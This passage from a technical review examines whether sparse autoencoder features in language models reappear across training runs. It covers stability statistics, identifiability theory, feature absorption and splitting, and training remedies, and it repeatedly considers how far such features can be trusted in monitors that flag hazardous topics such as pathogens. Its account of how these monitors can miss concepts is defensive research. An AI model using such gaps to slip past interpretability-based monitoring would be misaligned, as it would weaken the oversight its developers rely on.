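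To measure how often each latent reappears across training runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k$ set to 64. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. About 52 percent of latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5 percent. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 percent, even after ten billion tokens.

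Their test of SAE types supports Paulo and Belrose. With a ReLU SAE and an L1 penalty, 81 percent of latents were stable and 0.3 percent were unstable. However, that SAE explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia, where TopK SAEs were more consistent. One likely reason is that their mean includes every latent, and many latents in their ReLU SAE were rarely active and matched poorly.

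### Predicting stability from one run

Training 96 SAEs is practical for GPT-2 but would be very expensive for a frontier model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability that a developer could measure in a single SAE. They first trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia 70M, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64 percent of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56 percent at $k = 128$ and 3.4 percent at $k = 256$.

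Most latents in the $k = 256$ SAEs had stopped activating, but this doesn't fully explain the collapse, because only about 16 percent of those still in use were stable. A $k$ of 256 is above the commonly reported range of 32 to 150, so the result is more a warning about extreme settings than a description of typical SAEs. Within that range, Gerasimov and colleagues found a gentler decline, from 62 percent stable at $k = 32$ to 50 percent at $k = 80$.

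Lim and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's stability from six statistics of a single run, including how often and how strongly the latent is active. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier reached 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic, at 0.816, was "neighbor crowding", the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

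Latents in crowded regions were *more* stable, although the team had expected crowding to give each run more freedom to learn different directions. A latent in such a region could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong neighbour, so the researchers compared when matched latents were active on the same text. The typical correlation was 0.90 for the best match and almost zero for the second best, so the matches seem to be real.

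The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after the team rescaled the six statistics, but 0.414 without rescaling, worse than guessing. A developer could use a tool like this to choose which latents to put through a more resource-intensive check. However, the classifier still has to learn from several training runs on at least one model, and no one has tried it on anything close to a frontier model. All the SAEs received their data in the same order, so they probably agree more than fully independent runs would.

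### What the unstable latents contribute

Instability would matter less if the latents that fail to reappear were unimportant, and Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that they are. Their unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, against 0.44 percent for stable ones, and removing them did little damage to GPT-2's predictions. The descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the descriptions of stable latents. For "phrase", the figures were 4 percent and 32 percent.

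However, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in five of the ten models they tested, the latents that looked most important were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. They ranked each latent by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed it, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in other runs. In those five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, depending on the model, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

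Delisle and Tan traced the mismatch among the most important latents to a single direction. In the middle layers of many models, a few enormous values make activations vary mostly along one direction, which accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in their tests. An SAE can reconstruct this direction from many different combinations of latents, and different runs learn different combinations. These latents make up only about 1 percent of the dictionary but rank as the most important. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training, the share of the top 50 latents that matched across runs rose from 4–40 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, the matched share stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

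The two findings are compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues compared large random samples of stable and unstable latents, in which the few latents that rebuild the dominant direction would have little effect on the comparison. Delisle and Tan also found that importance and reproducibility rose together slightly across the full dictionary. But their result is a problem for anyone who chooses latents for a monitor by how much damage their removal does, because that method can select latents specific to one training run.

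Another reason for optimism, from Gerasimov and colleagues, is that unstable latents occupy a region of activation space that does recur across seeds. But the region's effective dimension was about 59 to 65 percent of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so knowing that a hazardous concept lies somewhere in it does little to locate the concept.

### Readable labels do not prove reproducibility

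For a developer with only one SAE, clear labels are only a loose guide to which latents are reliable. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more seeds had better labels on average, but many unmatched latents also had good labels. Besides the latent for Supreme Court citations, they describe one for words common in formal legal language. Its label scored 0.91 for predicting when the latent was active, but its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for their contrast, so the examples show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

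Labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words had activated the latent. Scores were similar for trained and random networks in many settings, especially with the larger models. When the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance.

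That last result suggests an explanation. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an SAE can find latents for particular words, and those latents are easy to describe. Latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in the trained models but not in the random ones.

An SAE trained on a network with random weights could plausibly contain an accurately labeled latent for the word "anthrax", and a monitor could use it to flag text containing that word. But the network could not write a sentence, let alone help anyone grow the bacterium, so the latent would be evidence about the text and not about the network's capabilities.

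Testing several seeds catches some of these cases, as it did when Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable latents in a random copy of GPT-2. Stability also gives some assurance about labels, because a latent's label will usually carry over to a close match in another run. Song and colleagues generated descriptions for matched latents from two runs and had a language model rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs of latents with a similarity above about 0.58, and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

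### What this implies for hazardous concepts

Because hazardous topics are presumably rare in ordinary text, it matters how steeply reproducibility falls with rarity. Song and colleagues grouped the latents of their TopK SAE by how often they were active, and measured how well each group matched across runs:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of latents | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
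| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.964 |

These SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, so a latent in the rarest group would have been active only about 50 to 1,200 times, leaving few examples to learn it from. Similarity between runs varied widely within this group, however, and some rare latents reappeared almost unchanged.

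Experiments with artificial data suggest one reason for the pattern. When the team gave an SAE too few latents for all the true features, the more common groups of features received a disproportionate share of the latents. A group that appeared ten times as often received about 25 times as many. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes SAEs specialised for particular subjects because ordinary SAEs represent rare concepts poorly.

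Rarity also makes a latent look unimportant in tests based on average prediction loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Suppose a latent for enhancing pathogens is active on one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2, a very large increase. The average loss rises by only 0.000002. If a latent for commas is active on one token in 50, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.01, the average rises by 0.0002. That is a hundred times as much, although only the pathogen latent would be useful to a biosecurity monitor. Evidence that unstable latents have little effect on average loss therefore doesn't show that they are unimportant for detecting hazards. A fairer test would measure how removing a latent affects the loss on hazardous text alone.

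SAE training has the same bias because it also minimises an average, so failing to represent a concept that appears once in a million tokens barely affects the reconstruction loss. A high overall reconstruction score can hide much larger gaps. One of Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance in the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

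Some hazard latents may be stable. Lim and colleagues found that activation frequency only weakly predicted stability, and Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that were active more often than those shared by all their SAEs. A monitor can also use broader concepts such as virology, which appear more often and may be more stable, though they would raise more false alarms. However, Lim and colleagues excluded latents active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens from their classifier, so its success provides no evidence about latents active less than once in 13,000 tokens. These may include many latents for specific hazards.

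No published study appears to have measured how often latents for hazardous topics reappear across seeds. Song and colleagues leave "less frequent yet potentially critical features" to future work. Researchers could run such a study with existing methods by training ten or more SAEs on one open model, using the same labelled texts to find hazard latents in each, and counting how often each latent recurs. They could also build a monitor from each SAE and compare hit rates on new hazardous requests, because monitors can flag the same requests even when their latents differ.

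## Why can the same activations be decomposed in several ways?

Two SAEs can learn different latents either because several dictionaries explain the activations equally well or because training fails to find the best one. Better optimisation might make the runs agree if one dictionary is clearly best, but not if several fit equally well. Both problems seem to occur with language-model activations.

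### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some differences between dictionaries don't matter. The order of the latents is arbitrary, and so is their scale, because a direction twice as long with a reading half as large adds the same thing to the reconstruction. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, write this freedom as

$$Dz = (D S^{-1} P^{\top})(P S z)$$

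Here $D$ holds the dictionary's directions as columns, $z$ is the list of readings, $P$ reorders the latents and $S$ rescales them. The two sides are always equal, so data can't be used to choose between the two decompositions. This is harmless for a developer, who can move each label to its latent's new index and rescale the thresholds.

The ambiguity becomes harmful when two dictionaries use different directions, so that no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. Labels and thresholds set for one dictionary then cannot be transferred to the other.

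Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn this into a formal definition. Take two SAEs of the same design, trained independently on unlimited data, with readings $z(x)$ and $z'(x)$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$. The design is nearly identifiable if a single reordering $\Pi$, which may also flip signs, satisfies both

$$\lVert z(x) - \Pi z'(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon_z \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert D - D' \Pi^{\top} \rVert \le \varepsilon_D$$

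for small tolerances $\varepsilon_z$ and $\varepsilon_D$ and almost every activation $x$. The definition covers the readings as well as the directions. It also makes no mention of the network's true features, which nobody can observe, so agreement between runs is necessary for finding them but not enough.

### Four directions in a plane

A two-dimensional example shows how the ambiguity arises. Suppose the dictionary has four directions of length 1: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The activation is the point $(2,1)$, and at most two latents may be active. There are six possible pairs. Two of them would need a negative reading, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce. The other four all rebuild the point exactly:

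| Directions used | Readings | Sum of readings |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 2.12 and 0.71 | 2.83 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 1 and 1.41 | 2.41 |
| $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 3 and 2.83 | 5.83 |

Reconstruction error is zero in every row, so it cannot distinguish the decompositions, and neither can a limit of two active latents. The L1 penalty can, because it is proportional to the sum of the readings. It is lowest for $(1,0)$ with $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the two directions on either side of the point.

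A penalty can single out one decomposition, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose the horizontal direction means "blue" and the vertical one "square", and the network built this activation from 2 units of blue and 1 of square. The diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ is then a latent for blue squares. The L1 penalty favours 1 unit of "blue" plus 1.41 of "blue square", so the reading for "blue" is half what it should be. A monitor that raised an alarm when "blue" passed 1.5 would miss this activation.

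The example also shows that two SAEs could share a dictionary and still activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any encoder that respects the sparsity limit has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. The theorem establishes only that such dictionaries exist. But in their tests on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$, matched directions had a mean similarity of 0.81, while only 40 percent of the latents active in either SAE were active in both. That is equivalent to sharing about 23 of the 40 latents each SAE activates on a token. The overlap in active latents is more relevant to a monitor than the similarity of directions, because a monitor reads the encoder's output.

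### When the answer is unique

Now suppose only one latent can be active at a time. Every activation then lies on one of four lines through the origin, and with enough points the lines are easy to identify. Any four directions that reconstruct all the points must lie along those lines. If two latents can be active at once, the points can fill the plane, and the lines are no longer visible.

The *spark condition* captures the difference. A dictionary $D$ satisfies it at sparsity level $k$ if, for any two lists of readings $z$ and $z'$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries each,

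$$Dz = Dz' \ \text{ implies } \ z = z'$$

Equivalently, no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions with nonzero weights adds up to zero. The four directions in the plane satisfy this for $k = 1$, since no two are parallel, but not for $k = 2$, as the table shows.

Hillar and Sommer proved that this condition is enough to pin down the whole dictionary, given the right data. Suppose a dictionary of $m$ directions satisfies the spark condition and generates every activation exactly, with at most $k$ directions at a time. Then there is a set of

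$$N = k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse combinations for which any other dictionary of $m$ directions that rebuilds them all, also with at most $k$ at a time, must be the original one apart from order and scale. The idea behind the proof is geometric. All activations built from the same $k$ directions lie in one flat region: a line for $k = 1$, a plane for $k = 2$. If each combination appears often enough, the rival dictionary has to use the same flat regions, and the way these regions intersect fixes the individual directions.

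Song and colleagues adapted this theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can be consistent. Their argument relies on a round-trip property, which means that decoding a sparse list of readings and then encoding the result returns the same list. This implies the spark condition, because if $Dz = Dz'$, the encoder receives the same input in both cases and must return the same list, so $z = z'$. But SAE training compares activations with their reconstructions and doesn't test the round trip on every possible sparse list, so it may encourage the property but doesn't guarantee it.

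The paper's small artificial test nearly met the theorem's conditions. The data held about 89 examples of each of the 560 possible trios of features, and a version of the theorem for randomly drawn mixtures needs only $k + 1$ examples of each trio, or four. This is consistent with the near-perfect recovery by TopK SAEs in that test.

### Which assumptions language models break

The theorem assumes exact sparsity and a perfect fit, but real SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained. A TopK SAE also uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a technical term, although there is no evidence that the network uses the same number of features for both.

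It also assumes that the dictionary has the right number of directions. With five latents for the four lines in the plane, the fifth could point anywhere without harming the reconstruction. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and there may not be one number that works throughout. Song and colleagues point out that an SAE that favours common features, as theirs did, can have too few latents for rare concepts and more than it needs for common ones, and that the spare latents can vary from run to run.

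The spark condition itself is easy to satisfy. With $k = 64$ in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, it requires every 128 directions to be independent, and random directions almost certainly are. But with imperfect reconstruction, combinations that *nearly* cancel cause trouble too. *Coherence*, written $\mu$, is a simple warning sign: it is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two different directions in the dictionary. A classical result guarantees unique readings when

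$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

For $k = 64$, coherence would have to be below 0.008. This is impossible for a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, whose coherence is at least about 0.035 however the directions are arranged. Even a dictionary that reached this minimum would guarantee uniqueness for only 14 active latents. Trained dictionaries have higher coherence. Nelson and colleagues note that SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, because an SAE's readings cannot be negative, and such pairs have almost the maximum coherence.

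Finally, the data must contain enough examples of enough combinations of active latents. For 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, there are about $10^{180}$ possible combinations, and even the random-sampling version of the theorem requires 65 examples of each. Researchers train SAEs on billions of tokens, which is far too few. More text also wouldn't help with concepts that always change together, like sentiment and topic in the earlier example.

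When these conditions fail, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but real dictionaries may still be unambiguous because the conditions are sufficient and often far from necessary. In Song and colleagues' test with 80 true features, the SAE recovered the features well from 50,000 examples, even though there were 29 billion possible combinations of eight features.

Weaker conditions may therefore be enough. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that actually occur. They take the latents active on any two inputs and require, for every list of readings $z$ that uses only those latents,

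$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

with a small $\delta$, so that the directions are close to perpendicular within each such set. If the combinations are also varied enough, two SAEs with low reconstruction error must have similar directions and similar readings, and the differences vanish as the error goes to zero. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, take another route. They acknowledge that the decomposition is not unique in general, then prove that their own training algorithm finds every feature when the data follow a particular statistical model. Both results show that superposition alone doesn't make features unrecoverable. Whether language-model activations are close enough to meeting either set of conditions is an empirical question.

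### Splitting and composition

The right dictionary size is unknown, so the effect of changing it matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts), and tests whether larger SAEs come closer to finding such units.

Bussmann and Leask began by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer. If a latent carries new information, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already covers that information, the reconstruction gets worse because the same content is counted twice. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an informal account of the work, compares two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, and 628 of these improved the reconstruction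 when added individually, which shows that the smaller SAE was incomplete. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of only 0.35.

Many of the remaining latents were finer versions of old ones. The 768-latent SAE had one latent for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 latents had separate ones for individual days. This is called feature splitting. It need not be a problem for a monitor, which can combine the split latents once someone has found them all.

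Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled *several* latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues explain why, using an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. Each combination latent is like the diagonal direction in the plane example. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information.

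The team looked for such combinations in a real SAE by training a second, much smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which had 49,152 latents. The smaller SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model shown descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

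The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. Breaking a direction into parts also doesn't show whether the network treats "Einstein" as one unit or several. The experiments covered two language models and no very large SAEs. They are good evidence that enlarging a dictionary won't produce a single correct list of features, but Leask and colleagues leave open whether such a list exists and could be found by other means.

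Splitting may also help explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. If an SAE has too few latents to split everything, one run may use them to separate the chemical elements and another to separate the days of the week. The stitching experiments compared SAEs of different sizes, so they don't show how much of the difference between seeds comes from splitting.

### Absorption

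After splitting, a general latent and its specific versions are easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still has a sensible label but no longer activates on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found absorption in *A is for Absorption* while testing whether SAEs have latents for the first letter of a word.

One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" had absorbed the general feature. The specific latent's direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but its activation was about five times the general latent's usual level, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching it off made the model much less able to name the first letter, but had no significant effect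 when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

When one feature implies another, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by representing both with a single latent. Suppose a parent feature $p$ ("starts with S") and a child feature $c$ ("short") have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is present at strength 1. Two separate latents add 2 to the L1 penalty, while a single latent pointing along $(p + c)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs the same activation and adds only 1.41. Merging them doesn't make reconstruction worse, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". The parent latent then fires only for the other words that start with S. In a TopK SAE, merging frees one of the $k$ active latents for another feature.

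Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate on examples containing both, and the direction of the child's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the remaining, independent features perfectly.

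Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of open ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly activates in its place. First letters also form an unusually tidy hierarchy, so the rates may not apply to other concepts.

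Suppose a hazard monitor uses only a latent that responds to dangerous pathogens in general, and anthrax is common enough in the training text to have its own latent. The general latent may then not activate on anthrax, in which case the monitor will miss it. The missed cases would tend to be the well-known ones. A developer can find these gaps by checking the monitor against a list of specific agents, then add the missing latents. Examining only the texts where the general latent is most active would not reveal them.

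Training with several seeds would not necessarily reveal absorption. Absorption lowers the training loss, so two runs can absorb the same words and learn features that match perfectly. The problem is more that training misses the intended feature than that it lacks a unique solution.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit along a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B's activations for colours, ages and temperatures too. When they moved activations along these curves, the model's answers changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the curves.

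An SAE can describe a circle in many equally good ways. Suppose one SAE covers the circle's plane with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. It can reconstruct any point in the plane perfectly as a mixture of the two nearest directions. A second run could learn the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees and also reconstruct every point perfectly. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, the average L1 penalty is the same too, so the two dictionaries have the same training loss.

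Yet the closest directions in the two dictionaries have a similarity of only 0.5, so none of the latents match at the usual threshold of 0.7. If the measure ignores sign, they match perfectly, because each direction in one dictionary is exactly opposite a direction in the other. The two SAEs found the same plane but divided it differently, and neither measure shows this.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. A small, fixed group of latents can span the whole region that contains it, or many latents can tile it, each responding to one part. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found neither in a pure form. The SAEs spread each concept over more latents than its dimensions required, and the latents' responses overlapped and were partly redundant. For the concept of calendar years, many latents responded to the final digit, so they became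 active every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

They suggest that this explains some of the instability between runs, since the same curved concept can be tiled in many ways. That fits the finding that unstable latents can lie in a shared region of activation space. But they don't measure how much of the instability comes from curved concepts, and nobody has shown that hazardous knowledge takes this form. If it does, a monitor that reads one latent would cover only part of the concept, and reading the whole group would work better.

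### Training can settle on different answers

Even if a single dictionary has the lowest possible SAE loss, training may not find it. Training starts from a random point and takes small steps that reduce the loss. It can stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Two runs with different seeds can therefore produce different dictionaries.

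The encoder adds a separate difficulty because it has to find sparse readings for a given dictionary in one simple step, and finding the best ones is a hard search problem. Nelson and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data, using an SAE that allows negative readings. The active latents in two runs overlapped by 49 percent, but the overlap rose to 91 percent when a slower search algorithm chose the readings for the same two dictionaries. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the encoders, since the dictionaries were already similar.

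Switching to a multi-step encoder, along with some other changes, brought the overlap on artificial data to 99.7 percent. On Pythia 160M, the more powerful encoder gave the best reconstruction of any SAE tested but made the runs agree less. The researchers infer that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle for this design, but they did not map the valleys in the loss or show that one solution is better than the rest. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations break the assumptions that held in the artificial data, and a more flexible encoder has more ways to fit those activations.

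### Is a unique explanation too much to ask for?

SAEs may not be the only source of the problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for competing explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

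The team found many parts of the network that could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly alone, and several consistent interpretations of what the neurons in a given part computed. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching activity in the network. Two different algorithms passed a strict causal test: when the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network, the outputs always agreed. Each algorithm also matched activity in several places in the network.

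Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation, and still got incompatible answers. This is a harder case for the pluralist than ecosystems and cells, which describe nature at different levels. Even full access to a network and perfect scores on causal tests don't guarantee a single explanation. Large language models may be less ambiguous, because a richer task might rule out more candidates. The explanations can also be useful without being unique. The team discusses a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to support good predictions or interventions, and a monitor that flags dangerous capabilities can meet it.

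Another response is to look for something that *is* unique. In August 2026, Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, proposed using the way activations change from layer to layer. They treat depth as time. Let $x_\ell$ be a token's activation at layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ the information that arrives from other tokens. They choose a list of functions of the activation, $\Psi(x)$, and look for matrices $A$ and $B$ that carry the list forward by one layer:

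$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) = A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell$$

Another team might describe the same information in different coordinates, replacing $\Psi$ with $T\Psi$ for some invertible matrix $T$. The matrix $A$ then becomes $TAT^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a particular pattern is multiplied at each step. The list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, apart from its order, which is arbitrary.

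Dhor and Chen prove that the error in estimating the spectrum shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. The estimates converged for all three language models they tested, and at almost exactly the predicted rate for Qwen3-8B-Base. The theory requires the chosen functions to be closed under the layer step, meaning that moving forward one layer never produces anything outside their span. When that is only roughly true, a different choice of functions can give a different spectrum.

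The result is unique but hard to interpret. The patterns belonging to the eigenvalues predicted which parts of a model mattered in a simple sentence-completion task better than random directions did, but worse than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". The spectrum can serve as a fingerprint of a network, but a developer could not label any part of it "enhancing pathogens" and monitor it.

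## Can training be changed so that the same features come back?

A remedy has to make SAE training runs with different starting points learn the same latents, ideally ones that the network uses. Reusing a seed doesn't achieve this, because it only makes the second run a copy of the first. For a hazard monitor, the remedy also has to work on rare concepts. Higher average agreement doesn't show that it does, because the gain may come only from common concepts. Researchers have tried changing the SAE, combining several SAEs and changing the network. Most of these remedies make runs agree more, but there is little evidence that they help with rare concepts.

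### Changing the SAE's design

In ordinary training, a latent's encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ can diverge. *Aligned Training* and *Ablating Archetypes* are both by Brzozowski and Chung, who measured this divergence with an alignment score, $e_i \cdot d_i$. In SAEs for three open models, the scores formed two clusters, near 1 and near 0. Latents with low scores were less likely to have a counterpart in a second SAE and tended to have worse labels.

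An SAE with a single latent shows why 1 is the natural value. Leaving out the offsets, it rebuilds an activation $x$ as $(e \cdot x)\,d$. If the result is exact, $x$ must be some multiple $s$ of $d$, so $s\,d = s\,(e \cdot d)\,d$, which requires $e \cdot d = 1$. Aligned training imposes this on every latent. It learns a free list of weights $a_i$ and computes the encoder direction from it:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

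The formula makes $e_i \cdot d_i$ equal 1 for any $a_i$. For example, $d = (1, 0)$ and $a = (0.3, 0.5)$ give $e = (1, 0.5)$. The encoder direction can still have a component perpendicular to $d_i$, which lets it compensate for overlap with other latents. Weight tying, an older method, makes the encoder and decoder directions identical but reconstructs activations less well.

Brzozowski and Chung compared TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Aligned runs agreed more than standard ones throughout training, though the paper plots this gain without giving a number. Reconstruction improved too. In smaller ReLU SAEs, the share of latents that never activate fell from about 20 percent to almost none. The method adds no settings to tune, and its measured drawbacks are small. On Gemma, standard SAEs were slightly better at separating correlated concepts when about 110 or fewer latents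 were active, which covers much of the usual range.

Part of the gain in agreement may come from reviving latents that never activated. Such latents get little training, so they stay near their random starting directions and match nothing in the other run. Reviving them would raise the average similarity even if the other latents agreed no better than before. The comparison also doesn't separate common latents from rare ones.

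Nelson and colleagues allowed negative readings and kept the $k$ largest in absolute value, which removed the need for pairs of nearly opposite directions. On Pythia 160M, the overlap in active latents between runs rose from 40 to 63 percent, while reconstruction error rose by about 7 percent. On DINOv2, an image model, the overlap hardly changed. A monitor would also need separate labels and thresholds for a latent's positive and negative readings, because the two may mean quite different things.

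Some gains in stability come from choosing another existing design. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, it raised the share of stable latents from 52 to 72 percent and cut the unstable share from 10 to 3 percent. The variance explained fell only from 89.2 to 87.6 percent, a worthwhile trade if stability matters.

The same team tried a change that might suit rare concepts better. The usual reconstruction loss is dominated by directions in which activations vary a lot, and they suspected that unstable latents lie in the quieter ones. They therefore replaced the squared error with

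$$r^{\top} (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ records how much activations vary in each direction. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the usual loss. With $\alpha = 1$ and a very small $\lambda$, an error in a direction with variance 1 counts a hundred times as much as an equal error in a direction with variance 100. Raising $\alpha$ reduced instability but made the variance explained much worse. Some of that fall was bound to happen, since variance explained is itself dominated by the directions that the new loss plays down. A test on rare concepts would be more informative, and they did not run one.

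### Penalising large weights

Another approach is to charge the SAE for the size of its weights. Jedryszek and Crook did this in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* by adding a term to the loss:

$$\lambda_w \sum_i \left( \lVert e_i \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i \rVert^2 \right)$$

These SAEs keep every decoder vector at length 1, so in practice the penalty acts only on the encoder. A latent keeps its encoder weights only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty on them.

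A training penalty was tested on TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia 70M with three seeds. Among latents that survived training, the share that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. However, the penalty left about 90 percent of the latents dead. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 survived in the SAE examined most closely. 35 percent of those is about 600 latents, while 2 percent of the full dictionary is about 330. So although the share rose more than tenfold, the number of reproducible latents may only have roughly doubled.

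The starting point was also unusually low. Lim and colleagues reported 64 percent for the same model at $k = 64$ without any weight penalty, though they counted matches differently. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing SAEs that were worse than usual to begin with.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by finding a better dictionary size. They leave it to future work to test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents and checking whether it is just as stable. They found some evidence that the surviving latents have more effect on the model's output. Forcing a latent to a high value changed the model's text in the expected way in 13.0 percent of trials, up from 6.3 percent. But these figures cover only latents with valid labels, and 115 of the 300 surviving latents they sampled had none, while all 300 sampled from the unpenalised SAE had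 one.

The penalty seems poorly suited to a hazard monitor. It shrinks a latent's weights at every training step, but a latent for a rare pathogen improves the reconstruction only on the few tokens where it is active. Such latents are likely to be among the first to disappear. Features would then match across runs partly because all the runs had stopped representing the concept.

### Tying directions to the data

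Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed building the dictionary out of real activations. Their method, designed for image models, first groups activations into clusters and takes the average of each cluster. These averages are the archetypes, $c_1, c_2, \dots$ Each decoder direction must then be a weighted average of archetypes:

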